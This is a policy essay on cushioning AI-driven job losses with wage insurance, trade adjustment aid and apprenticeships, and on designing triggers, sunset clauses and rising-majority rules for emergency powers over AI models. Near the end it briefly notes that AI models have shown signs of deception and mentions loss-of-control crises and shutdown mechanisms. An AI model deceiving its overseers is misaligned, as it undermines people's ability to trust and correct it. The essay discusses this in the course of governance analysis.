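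That result is better than retraining's reputation suggests. But with AI, a skill that lasted ten years in the 2000s may now last much less time. Solon and Gramm write in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that past efforts to cushion such transitions did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else. Hyman's study contradicts the first claim for the people TAA reached.

But Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached too few displaced workers. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets and attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to competition from Chinese imports. Public money did flow to the hardest-hit places, but mainly through disability, retirement and medical benefits, with only a tiny part coming from TAA. In a 2021 follow-up, they found that the surge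 in imports had levelled off around 2010, but these places still had lower employment and incomes in 2019.

Jacob Leibenluft draws lessons for AI from this history in Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). According to the Economic Security Project's summary in *Shaping Markets*, the lessons are that aid should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers make their own choices. Leibenluft also cites research that partly blames the failure to respond for the rise of right-wing populism in the United States and other rich countries. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary and governor of Rhode Island, told the Hoover Institution audience that three or four million people had lost manufacturing jobs, and "we are still paying the price for that".

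TAA's requirement to prove the cause of a layoff would be even harder to meet with AI. Imports leave customs records, but a law firm that hires two paralegals instead of five may not know how much AI influenced the decision. An AI-only programme would have to settle that question for every applicant, which would delay payments. Covering everyone who permanently loses a job, whatever the reason, would be simpler. This would cost more, but workers whose jobs moved to China or disappeared in a recession need the money just as much.

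### Wage insurance, with an example

Congress later added wage insurance to TAA for workers aged 50 and over. According to Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024), it paid up to half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, if the new job paid $50,000 or less. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total. AI Frontiers reports that the programme raised the probability of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits.

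This is the best evidence for any tool in the table, but it covers older workers who had lost their jobs to trade. A 30-year-old programmer might have found a new job just as fast without the subsidy, in which case the government would get less back.

The economist Robert Litan has promoted a broader version for more than 20 years. *Insuring America's workers in a new era of offshoring*, which he wrote with Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren for Brookings in 2005, proposed insurance for full-time workers who permanently lost a job and took another at lower pay. It would have paid them half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 a year, for two years. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published in October 2026, proposed a new scheme for workers displaced by AI and estimated its cost.

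The 2005 terms show how such insurance differs from emergency aid. Suppose a woman loses a job that paid $60,000, looks for work for six months and takes a job at $45,000. The insurance pays her half of the $15,000 difference, or $7,500 a year. In the version Litan described in Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016), the two-year limit starts on the day she loses her job, so she gets payments for 18 months, or $11,250 in total. Each month she spends looking for work costs her $625 in insurance payments, which gives her a reason to take a job quickly.

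Now suppose that Congress instead votes a one-off payment of $11,250 to everyone who loses a job. She gets the same total, but other people don't:

| New job after six months | One-off payment | Wage insurance over two years |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $11,250 | $0 |
| $45,000 | $11,250 | $11,250 |
| $30,000 | $11,250 | $15,000 (at the cap) |
| None within two years | $11,250 | $0 |

The one-off payment gives money to people who have already recovered and too little to people whose pay has halved. But it arrives when people have no wage, and it helps those who never find work. Wage insurance pays nothing while people look for work, so it can't replace unemployment benefit.

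Neither covers most of the woman's loss. In the two years after losing her job, she earns $67,500 instead of $120,000, before taxes and benefits. The $11,250 replaces about a fifth of the $52,500 she loses. When the insurance ends, she still earns $15,000 a year less than she used to, with no further compensation.

The insurance also rewards her for taking a worse job. During the two years, moving from a $45,000 job to a $50,000 one would raise her income by only $2,500, because the insurance payment would shrink. This incentive may be worth accepting to get people back to work, but taking the worse job would be a mistake for someone who could have found a much better one by searching for another three months.

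### Is permanent insurance too expensive?

A permanent programme needs staff, rules and a budget even if AI displaces hardly anyone. Opponents can fairly ask why taxpayers should fund one when half of a panel of leading economists expect no net job loss. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* also argues for targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention, because AI's effects will be uneven.

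Insurance pays only people who suffer a loss, so most of its cost disappears if there are no losses. If every claimant received $7,500 a year, as the woman in the example does, 100,000 claimants would cost $750 million a year and a million would cost $7.5 billion. Brainard, Litan and Warren estimated about $3.5 billion a year for their whole programme in 2005, when AI was not a factor. Keeping the offices and computers running would cost much less. Solon and Gramm's warning that safety nets could idle millions of workers doesn't fit wage insurance very well, since people have to work to receive it.

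The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He calculates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk of loss would cost about $300 a year, and the premium falls as the risk falls. But that premium covers only one year of wages for each worker who loses a job. Workers whose skills AI made permanently worthless might need ten years of wages, and insurance that paid that much would cost about ten times as much.

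The bigger financial danger is a surge in claims, because ordinary insurance relies on most people who pay in not claiming at the same time. With ten million claimants, the bill would reach $75 billion a year, just as the government was losing income tax from the same people. Wage insurance would also be of little use if there were few jobs left to take.

In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes two tiers of support. If AI caused only short spells of unemployment, displaced workers would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, the government would rely more on a guaranteed income and put less emphasis on encouraging people to look for jobs. In 2026, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner modelled several long-term combinations of productivity growth, inequality and job loss, and likewise put a high value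 on policies that would work in many of them.

In its June 2026 economic framework, the AI company Anthropic admits that it can't forecast AI's capabilities a few years ahead and says it aims to "buy time" for workers, firms and governments to adapt. According to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, Anthropic suggests training grants, easier occupational licensing and wage insurance for a milder rise in unemployment. The company has an interest in taxpayers supporting workers its products may displace, but that doesn't make wage insurance a bad idea.

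Other people want the industry to pay. The American Prospect's *Tax AI, Create Jobs* (2026), an article on Representative Greg Casar's website, calls for a mass employment programme funded by taxing AI, because unemployment could reach Great Depression levels. If AI companies' profits grew as other people's wages shrank, a tax on those profits would bring in more money as the need increased. Payroll taxes, which now fund unemployment insurance, would bring in less.

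Private money can test some of these ideas but won't be enough. Raimondo's organisation Raise Us, which aims to help people whose jobs are changed by AI move into new ones, is starting with half a billion dollars. She says in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that it will need much more. Half a billion dollars would fund the 2005 wage insurance proposal for less than two months.

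Building the offices and computer systems before a surge in claims costs little, and the pandemic showed how expensive it can be to lack them. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, goes further, arguing that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

A permanent programme can still disappear. Congress let the authorisation for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapse in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the Labor Department stopped accepting new petitions, including from older workers who would have qualified for wage insurance. Social Security has lasted much longer, partly because nearly every worker pays into it and expects to benefit, while few voters ever had reason to care about TAA. Insurance that covers every displaced worker would probably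 have more defenders than a programme for people who can prove they lost their jobs to AI.

### Who helps people who never got the job?

Wage insurance doesn't help a 22-year-old graduate who can't find a first job in software, because she has no previous wage to compare with a new one. She usually can't claim unemployment benefits either, since eligibility depends on past earnings. Yet the payroll data show the clearest losses in her age group. A September 2026 Equitable Growth report includes new entrants among the people who need to be able to search for work or retrain.

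The framework in Brookings' June report is useful here because it covers more than payments. It sorts policies into four kinds:

- **Brakes** slow down the automation of jobs. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals.
- **Steers** influence what employers and workers choose. New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace people with AI, or withholding subsidies from them.
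- **Buffers** reduce the harm to people who lose out. Unemployment benefit, wage insurance and retraining all belong here.
- **Shifts** change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth, for example through a four-day week or a public fund that holds shares in AI companies.

Brakes mostly protect people who are already employed. The Illinois law may save a teacher's job, but it doesn't require a college to hire new teachers. Some brakes also serve purposes that have little to do with jobs, such as protecting patients from bad advice.

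Steering people toward particular jobs could do more for graduates. Brookings suggests recruiting many more people into nursing and the building trades, which are short of workers and less vulnerable to AI, and finds support in both parties for expanding paid apprenticeships. This requires some forecasting, and forecasts can be wrong. Ten years ago, steering students into software would have looked very sensible, but many of those jobs now look vulnerable to AI.

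Institutional changes can also help people who have never had a job. If every adult received a dividend from a public fund, a new graduate would get the same amount as someone who had worked for 30 years. But a dividend small enough to be affordable now wouldn't cover her living costs or give her the training to become a programmer.

Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions administer unemployment benefits and retraining, much as union-linked funds do in Sweden and Denmark. People who lost a job would then come into contact with a union and might join it. Fewer than 6% of private-sector workers in the United States are union members, and Brookings found that those most exposed to AI are the least likely to be. The plan would give these workers more say over how employers introduce AI, but unions would have to expand a great deal before they could run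 a national programme.

Different workers need different kinds of support. Brookings estimates that 6.1 million Americans in clerical and administrative jobs would struggle to find new work if AI displaced them, according to the Economic Security Project. Many of them could use wage insurance, but a graduate looking for her first job has no earlier wage to insure and needs an employer to hire her. A firm that uses AI for entry-level work saves money now, and it can hire experienced staff from its competitors later as long as they keep training beginners. Subsidised apprenticeships would pay firms for some of the training they all rely on, and a government could start offering them in occupations exposed to AI before it knows how many other jobs AI will take.

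## Can emergency powers be agreed in advance?

Wage insurance can pay out quickly because legislators settle the terms before anyone loses a job. They could similarly decide in advance who may use powers over AI companies, on what evidence and for how long, and leave the choice of measure to the officials who face the event. Such a law needs a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that sets off a specified measure when met. It also needs a sunset clause, which ends the measure on a set date unless somebody renews it. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 had neither a trigger nor a sunset clause.

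### If-then commitments

AI companies have experimented with triggers since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company or regulator commits to having certain protections ready if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying release or further development if those protections aren't ready.

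His main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and with the model's help would have more than a 10% chance of success. A developer with such a model would have to make sure that even determined users couldn't get the advice and that terrorists couldn't steal the model's weights. Until it could do both, it shouldn't release or even store the model.

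Nobody can test this ability directly, because the test would involve making a weapon. Testers mostly use easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. A model that does badly on these is probably far from dangerous, but doing well doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the protections when a model seems to be getting close to having the ability.

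People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still accept the same commitment, because it provides protections next year if the danger comes then and requires little more than some tests if it never comes.

Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary commitments to restrain companies that expect large profits. He suggests that early commitments include an escape clause in case a less careful rival gets close to building something more capable. He also thinks the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. For example, a law firm that hires slightly fewer trainees every year would never set off such a trigger.

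If-then commitments are now a key part of companies' safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that ministries and courts use them too, so that a pattern of incidents would automatically tighten access to an AI system or suspend it. Xavier has not tested the proposal.

### What would a government have to be able to do?

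A trigger achieves little if nobody can carry out the measure it calls for. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start from that problem. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. The researchers would instead take many different scenarios and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. They did this in four steps:

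1. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm. Three such features give 2³ = 8 combinations, and they looked for scenarios to cover them all. This produced just under 30 scenarios.
2. They listed 65 capabilities, each an action paired with a target. "Contain" paired with "deployment", for example, means cutting off AI systems that people are already using.
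3. They asked three questions about each capability in each scenario. Does the situation call for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? Then they scored its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. They applied decision rules. A "no-regret" rule, for instance, counts the scenarios in which a capability is needed, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and has no severe side effects.

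Choosing scenarios by their features helps planners avoid basing their plans on whatever people currently fear. American emergency planners used 15 scenarios in the 2000s, and 12 of them involved terrorism.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and judged that a government could improvise one of them. The gap between what a response needed and what officials could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The low figure for cyberattacks fits the PHP emergency, in which Britain already had an agency that knew whom to call. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response would fail if any one of 12 capabilities were missing.

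Mengesha and colleagues treat these numbers as illustrations, since they did the rating themselves and rated each item at most twice. The ranking also depends on the rule used to produce it. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules, as expected when the rules count scenarios and nearly every crisis needs somebody in charge. But such coordination is rarely enough. When the team counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed AI.

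The recommendation that is easiest to carry out is for governments to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now and check that its contacts with AI companies and allied regulators work. The recommendations deliberately leave out triggers, so a government would still have to decide when to use its preparations.

### Ready-made tools and set responses

Researchers at Chatham House want governments to draft AI agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. American officials did this with an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. They had a full draft years before other countries were willing to adopt it in 2016. An AI agreement could be written in modules, so that governments could use the parts that fitted the event.

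Within each country, contingency powers would take effect automatically when predefined conditions were met. Officials could then demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions and open emergency channels to other governments, within limits set by the courts and under strict transparency requirements. The researchers also want developers to build in ways to shut their systems down, because a legal power to stop an AI system is useless if nobody has the technical means to do it.

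Bailey, the critic of the June order, would tie the response to a severity score. Security specialists already score software flaws this way, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have drafted a similar method for risks from AI models. Each level would lead to an action set in advance. For example, a developer might have 30 days to repair a safeguard after a low score, while a higher score might mean limiting the model to vetted users, and the highest might mean suspending it. Bailey also wants the law to settle who decides, on what evidence, and with what notice and recourse.

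Tying the response automatically to a severity score would make officials more predictable and let a company work out in advance what a weakness would cost it. But any error in the score would carry over into the response. In October the PHP flaws circulated online with an exaggerated severity score the day before the fix came out. An automatic system would have overreacted, so somebody needs the power to correct a score quickly.

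### What if the executive won't cooperate?

Most of these designs assume that officials will use their powers in good faith. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* makes the opposite assumption and argues that AI laws should keep working under an administration hostile to them, just as an aircraft can land after losing an engine.

Its main example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. The bill covers reports of dangers that an employee reasonably believes exist, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee punished for such a report would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. Officials therefore couldn't block a case by doing nothing, though they could still issue a hasty and badly argued decision.

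The essay also favours giving Congress its own technical experts again. The Office of Technology Assessment provided that expertise from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. With such an office, legislators wouldn't have to rely for technical advice on lobbyists or on the administration they are supposed to check.

The essay concedes that spreading authority also slows down a good administration. The 180-day limit is also far too long in an emergency, since Commerce imposed and withdrew its June controls in a tenth of that time. But letting somebody else act after a deadline would work just as well with a limit of a few days.

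### Ackerman's rising majorities

Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman worried that each new attack would produce another set of permanent restrictions. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed letting the government act at once but making each extension harder to get than the last.

| Stage | Longest duration | Approval needed | Votes in a 435-member House |
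|---|---|---|---|
| Government acts alone | One week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | None |
| First extension | Two or three months | Simple majority | 218 |
| Second extension | Two months | 60% | 261 |
| Third extension | Two months | 70% | 305 |
| Each later extension | Two months | 80% | 348 |

After roughly six months, a little over a fifth of the members could end the emergency. Ackerman expected this to restrain the government from the start, because a president who needs the opposition's votes in two months has a reason to use the powers carefully. Opposition members would hold a majority on the oversight committees and see every document immediately, so that legislators could judge for themselves. He later wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake" in the exact numbers.

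South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60%. When Ackerman was writing, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or about 67%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. To prevent this, the required majority has to rise above the share of seats one party can win.

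Ackerman's plan also allowed the government to detain people on mere suspicion. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, saw a moral blind spot in the plan, and Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, objected to talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. Suspending a software product for a month is much less serious than locking people up, so the voting rule is easier to defend for AI.

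Two other features of Ackerman's scheme transfer less well to AI. He insisted on an actual attack as the trigger, because he wanted emergency powers to reassure a frightened public and thought ordinary law could handle mere threats. If a model might help someone make a weapon, a restriction that had to wait for an attack would come too late. His scheme also assumes that the danger will pass, but a dangerous model will be just as dangerous six months later. A restriction that was still needed could then lapse, because renewing it requires rising majorities. Congress would have about six months to replace it with an ordinary law. The drug law of 1938 took about eight months once the deaths were known, even with a bill already drafted, and recent Congresses have been much slower with AI.

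### A sample clause

The clause below combines these ideas for the United States. It is only an illustration, and no legislator has proposed it.

1. The Secretary of Commerce may restrict a named AI model if two bodies find that it gives substantially more help with a major cyberattack or a weapon of mass destruction than anything already available to the public. The two bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and an independent testing organisation from a list that Congress has approved.
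2. If waiting for these findings could allow irreversible harm, the Secretary may act at once, but the order lapses after 72 hours unless both bodies confirm the danger.
3. The Secretary may require the developer to repair a safeguard, limit the model to vetted users or suspend it, and must choose the mildest measure that would work.
4. The order ends after 30 days.
5. Congress may renew the order for 60 days by a simple majority in both houses. The next 60 days require 60%, the next 70%, and every later renewal 80%. The Secretary may not issue a new order on the same evidence.
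6. The Secretary must publish the reasons within 48 hours, and give any secret evidence to a congressional committee on which the president's opponents hold a majority.
7. The developer and its customers may challenge the order in a federal court, which must rule within ten days.
8. The Secretary may not use export controls or any other power to restrict a model on these grounds.

Thirty days is longer than Ackerman would let a government act alone, but shorter than the roughly 45 days the FRONTIER Act bill allows for a provisional order. The ban on using other powers is essential, because without it officials will use any easier law that gets the same result.

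The facts of June 2026 show what the clause would and wouldn't have changed.

| | The order of 12 June | Under the sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the danger | Other agencies did not review it | CAISI and outside testers, by 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June |
| Measure | A ban on foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to cut off everyone | A repair, a limit to vetted users or a suspension |
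| Reasons | Never published | Public by Sunday 14 June |
| End date | None; it lasted 18 days | 15 June without confirmation, otherwise 12 July at the latest |
| Reimposing it | Possible without stated criteria | Only on new evidence |

The comparison with other models would have mattered most. If the testers had agreed with Anthropic that other public models could do the same, the controls would have lapsed after three days instead of 18. If officials knew of something worse, they would have had to show it to the testers.

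The 30-day limit would have changed little because Commerce withdrew the order sooner, although customers would have known the latest date it could end. The clause might not have prevented the first weekend's disruption either, because the Secretary could still have suspended Fable 5 that Friday evening if nothing milder seemed likely to work.

The 72-hour limit could also be too short. If the danger was real but hard to confirm, the model would go back online before the testers had finished. A longer limit would reduce that risk but prolong any unjustified shutdown. Three days is defensible for a model like Fable 5 because government testers had worked on its safeguards before the launch, but it might not be for a model they had never seen.

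### Can anyone measure the trigger?

The clause depends on the words "substantially more help", and testers could disagree about what they mean. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that using a number instead, though it looks more precise, may not resolve much of the disagreement.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since models that help build their successors could advance faster than the safeguards. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the threshold is reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

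In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that than above it. But it also said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

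After reading both versions, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. At that rate, a year brings 23.6 months of progress, about 11 days short of the 24 months that the threshold requires.

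Nobody can measure progress that finely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's own estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Measuring a single model can also be hard. Earlier in the year, METR could not give a precise time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview because its tests became unreliable above 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR has since built harder tasks, but models will probably become too capable for those to measure as well.

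On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Allowing this is reasonable because benchmarks show a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic had admitted eight days earlier that it previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing it, and Zinner points out that the company hasn't said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

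Legislators could deal with some of this uncertainty by allowing mild measures on weak evidence and requiring strong evidence for severe ones. If estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, they could reasonably require more record-keeping and outside access immediately, but halt training only if even the low estimates were above 2.

### Who decides that the trigger has been met?

Anthropic defined the threshold, measured its own progress and announced the result. It also decided what the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic can also change the policy, which it calls a voluntary framework, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company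 replaced simple definitions of its thresholds with more detailed ones.

Frequent revision can be reasonable, because a company has to change its policy to correct gaps in it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. But the freedom to revise also lets a developer move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient.

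Anthropic did eventually announce that it had met its own threshold, so companies that judge themselves don't always decide in their own favour. It made the announcement in a filing for investors, where a misleading statement can have legal consequences. But the admission placed a fairly light burden on the company. The policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic checks on how the company's models behave, and records of critical development work. It also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

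Other companies' promises have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 comparison, gave one developer only 25% for a promise to pause if it couldn't reduce a risk enough, because the promise had no clear threshold and no process for pausing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests instead asking what people in 2020 would have written down as grounds for a pause. Signs of deception in AI models would probably have been on the list, and models have since shown such signs without any company pausing. This is a fair warning about how easily people get used to such behaviour, but it doesn't prove that a pause was right, because people in 2020 knew much less about what the behaviour means.

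Governments have the same conflict of interest. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so a secretary who wanted to punish a company could pressure CAISI's staff. The sample clause therefore also requires outside testers. Ackerman recounts how the Roman Republic handled this problem: a consul could appoint a dictator for up to six months but could never appoint himself. None of the about 90 dictators appointed over three centuries overstayed his term.

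Outside testers can be captured too, especially if AI companies pay them, and Congress could fill its list with friends of the president. The rising majorities would also be weaker in a statute than in a constitution, because a later Congress could repeal them by an ordinary vote. The clause would make abuse slower and more visible, but it couldn't stop a president whose party firmly controlled Congress and who ignored the courts.

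### How much time does a six-week delay buy?

Twenty days after announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and the plans in the company's policy did not include a pause. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not slow down on its own. The delay therefore went further than the company's written commitments, but it was ad hoc and depended on the judgement of the company's leaders.

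The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day Anthropic waits.

This is a model's estimate and nobody can observe the alternative, but a small number makes sense because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't stopped. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-week halt to all progress would leave AI time horizons about 23% shorter than they would otherwise have been, and a halt of two or three days would leave them less than 2% shorter.

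The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own safeguards. Its engineers get the full six weeks to improve security before they have a more powerful model to protect, whatever other companies do. PHP's developers needed about ten weeks to produce their fix once they made it a priority, so six weeks is enough for some serious repairs. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, which gives its staff time to look for problems before the model helps build the next one.

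Slowing dangerous capabilities by weeks instead of days would require a rule that binds every leading developer, including those abroad. A single company can make its own pause more credible much sooner by publishing in advance the security and alignment tests it must pass before training resumes. Outsiders could then tell whether the company resumed training because it had finished the work or because the pause had reached its planned end date.
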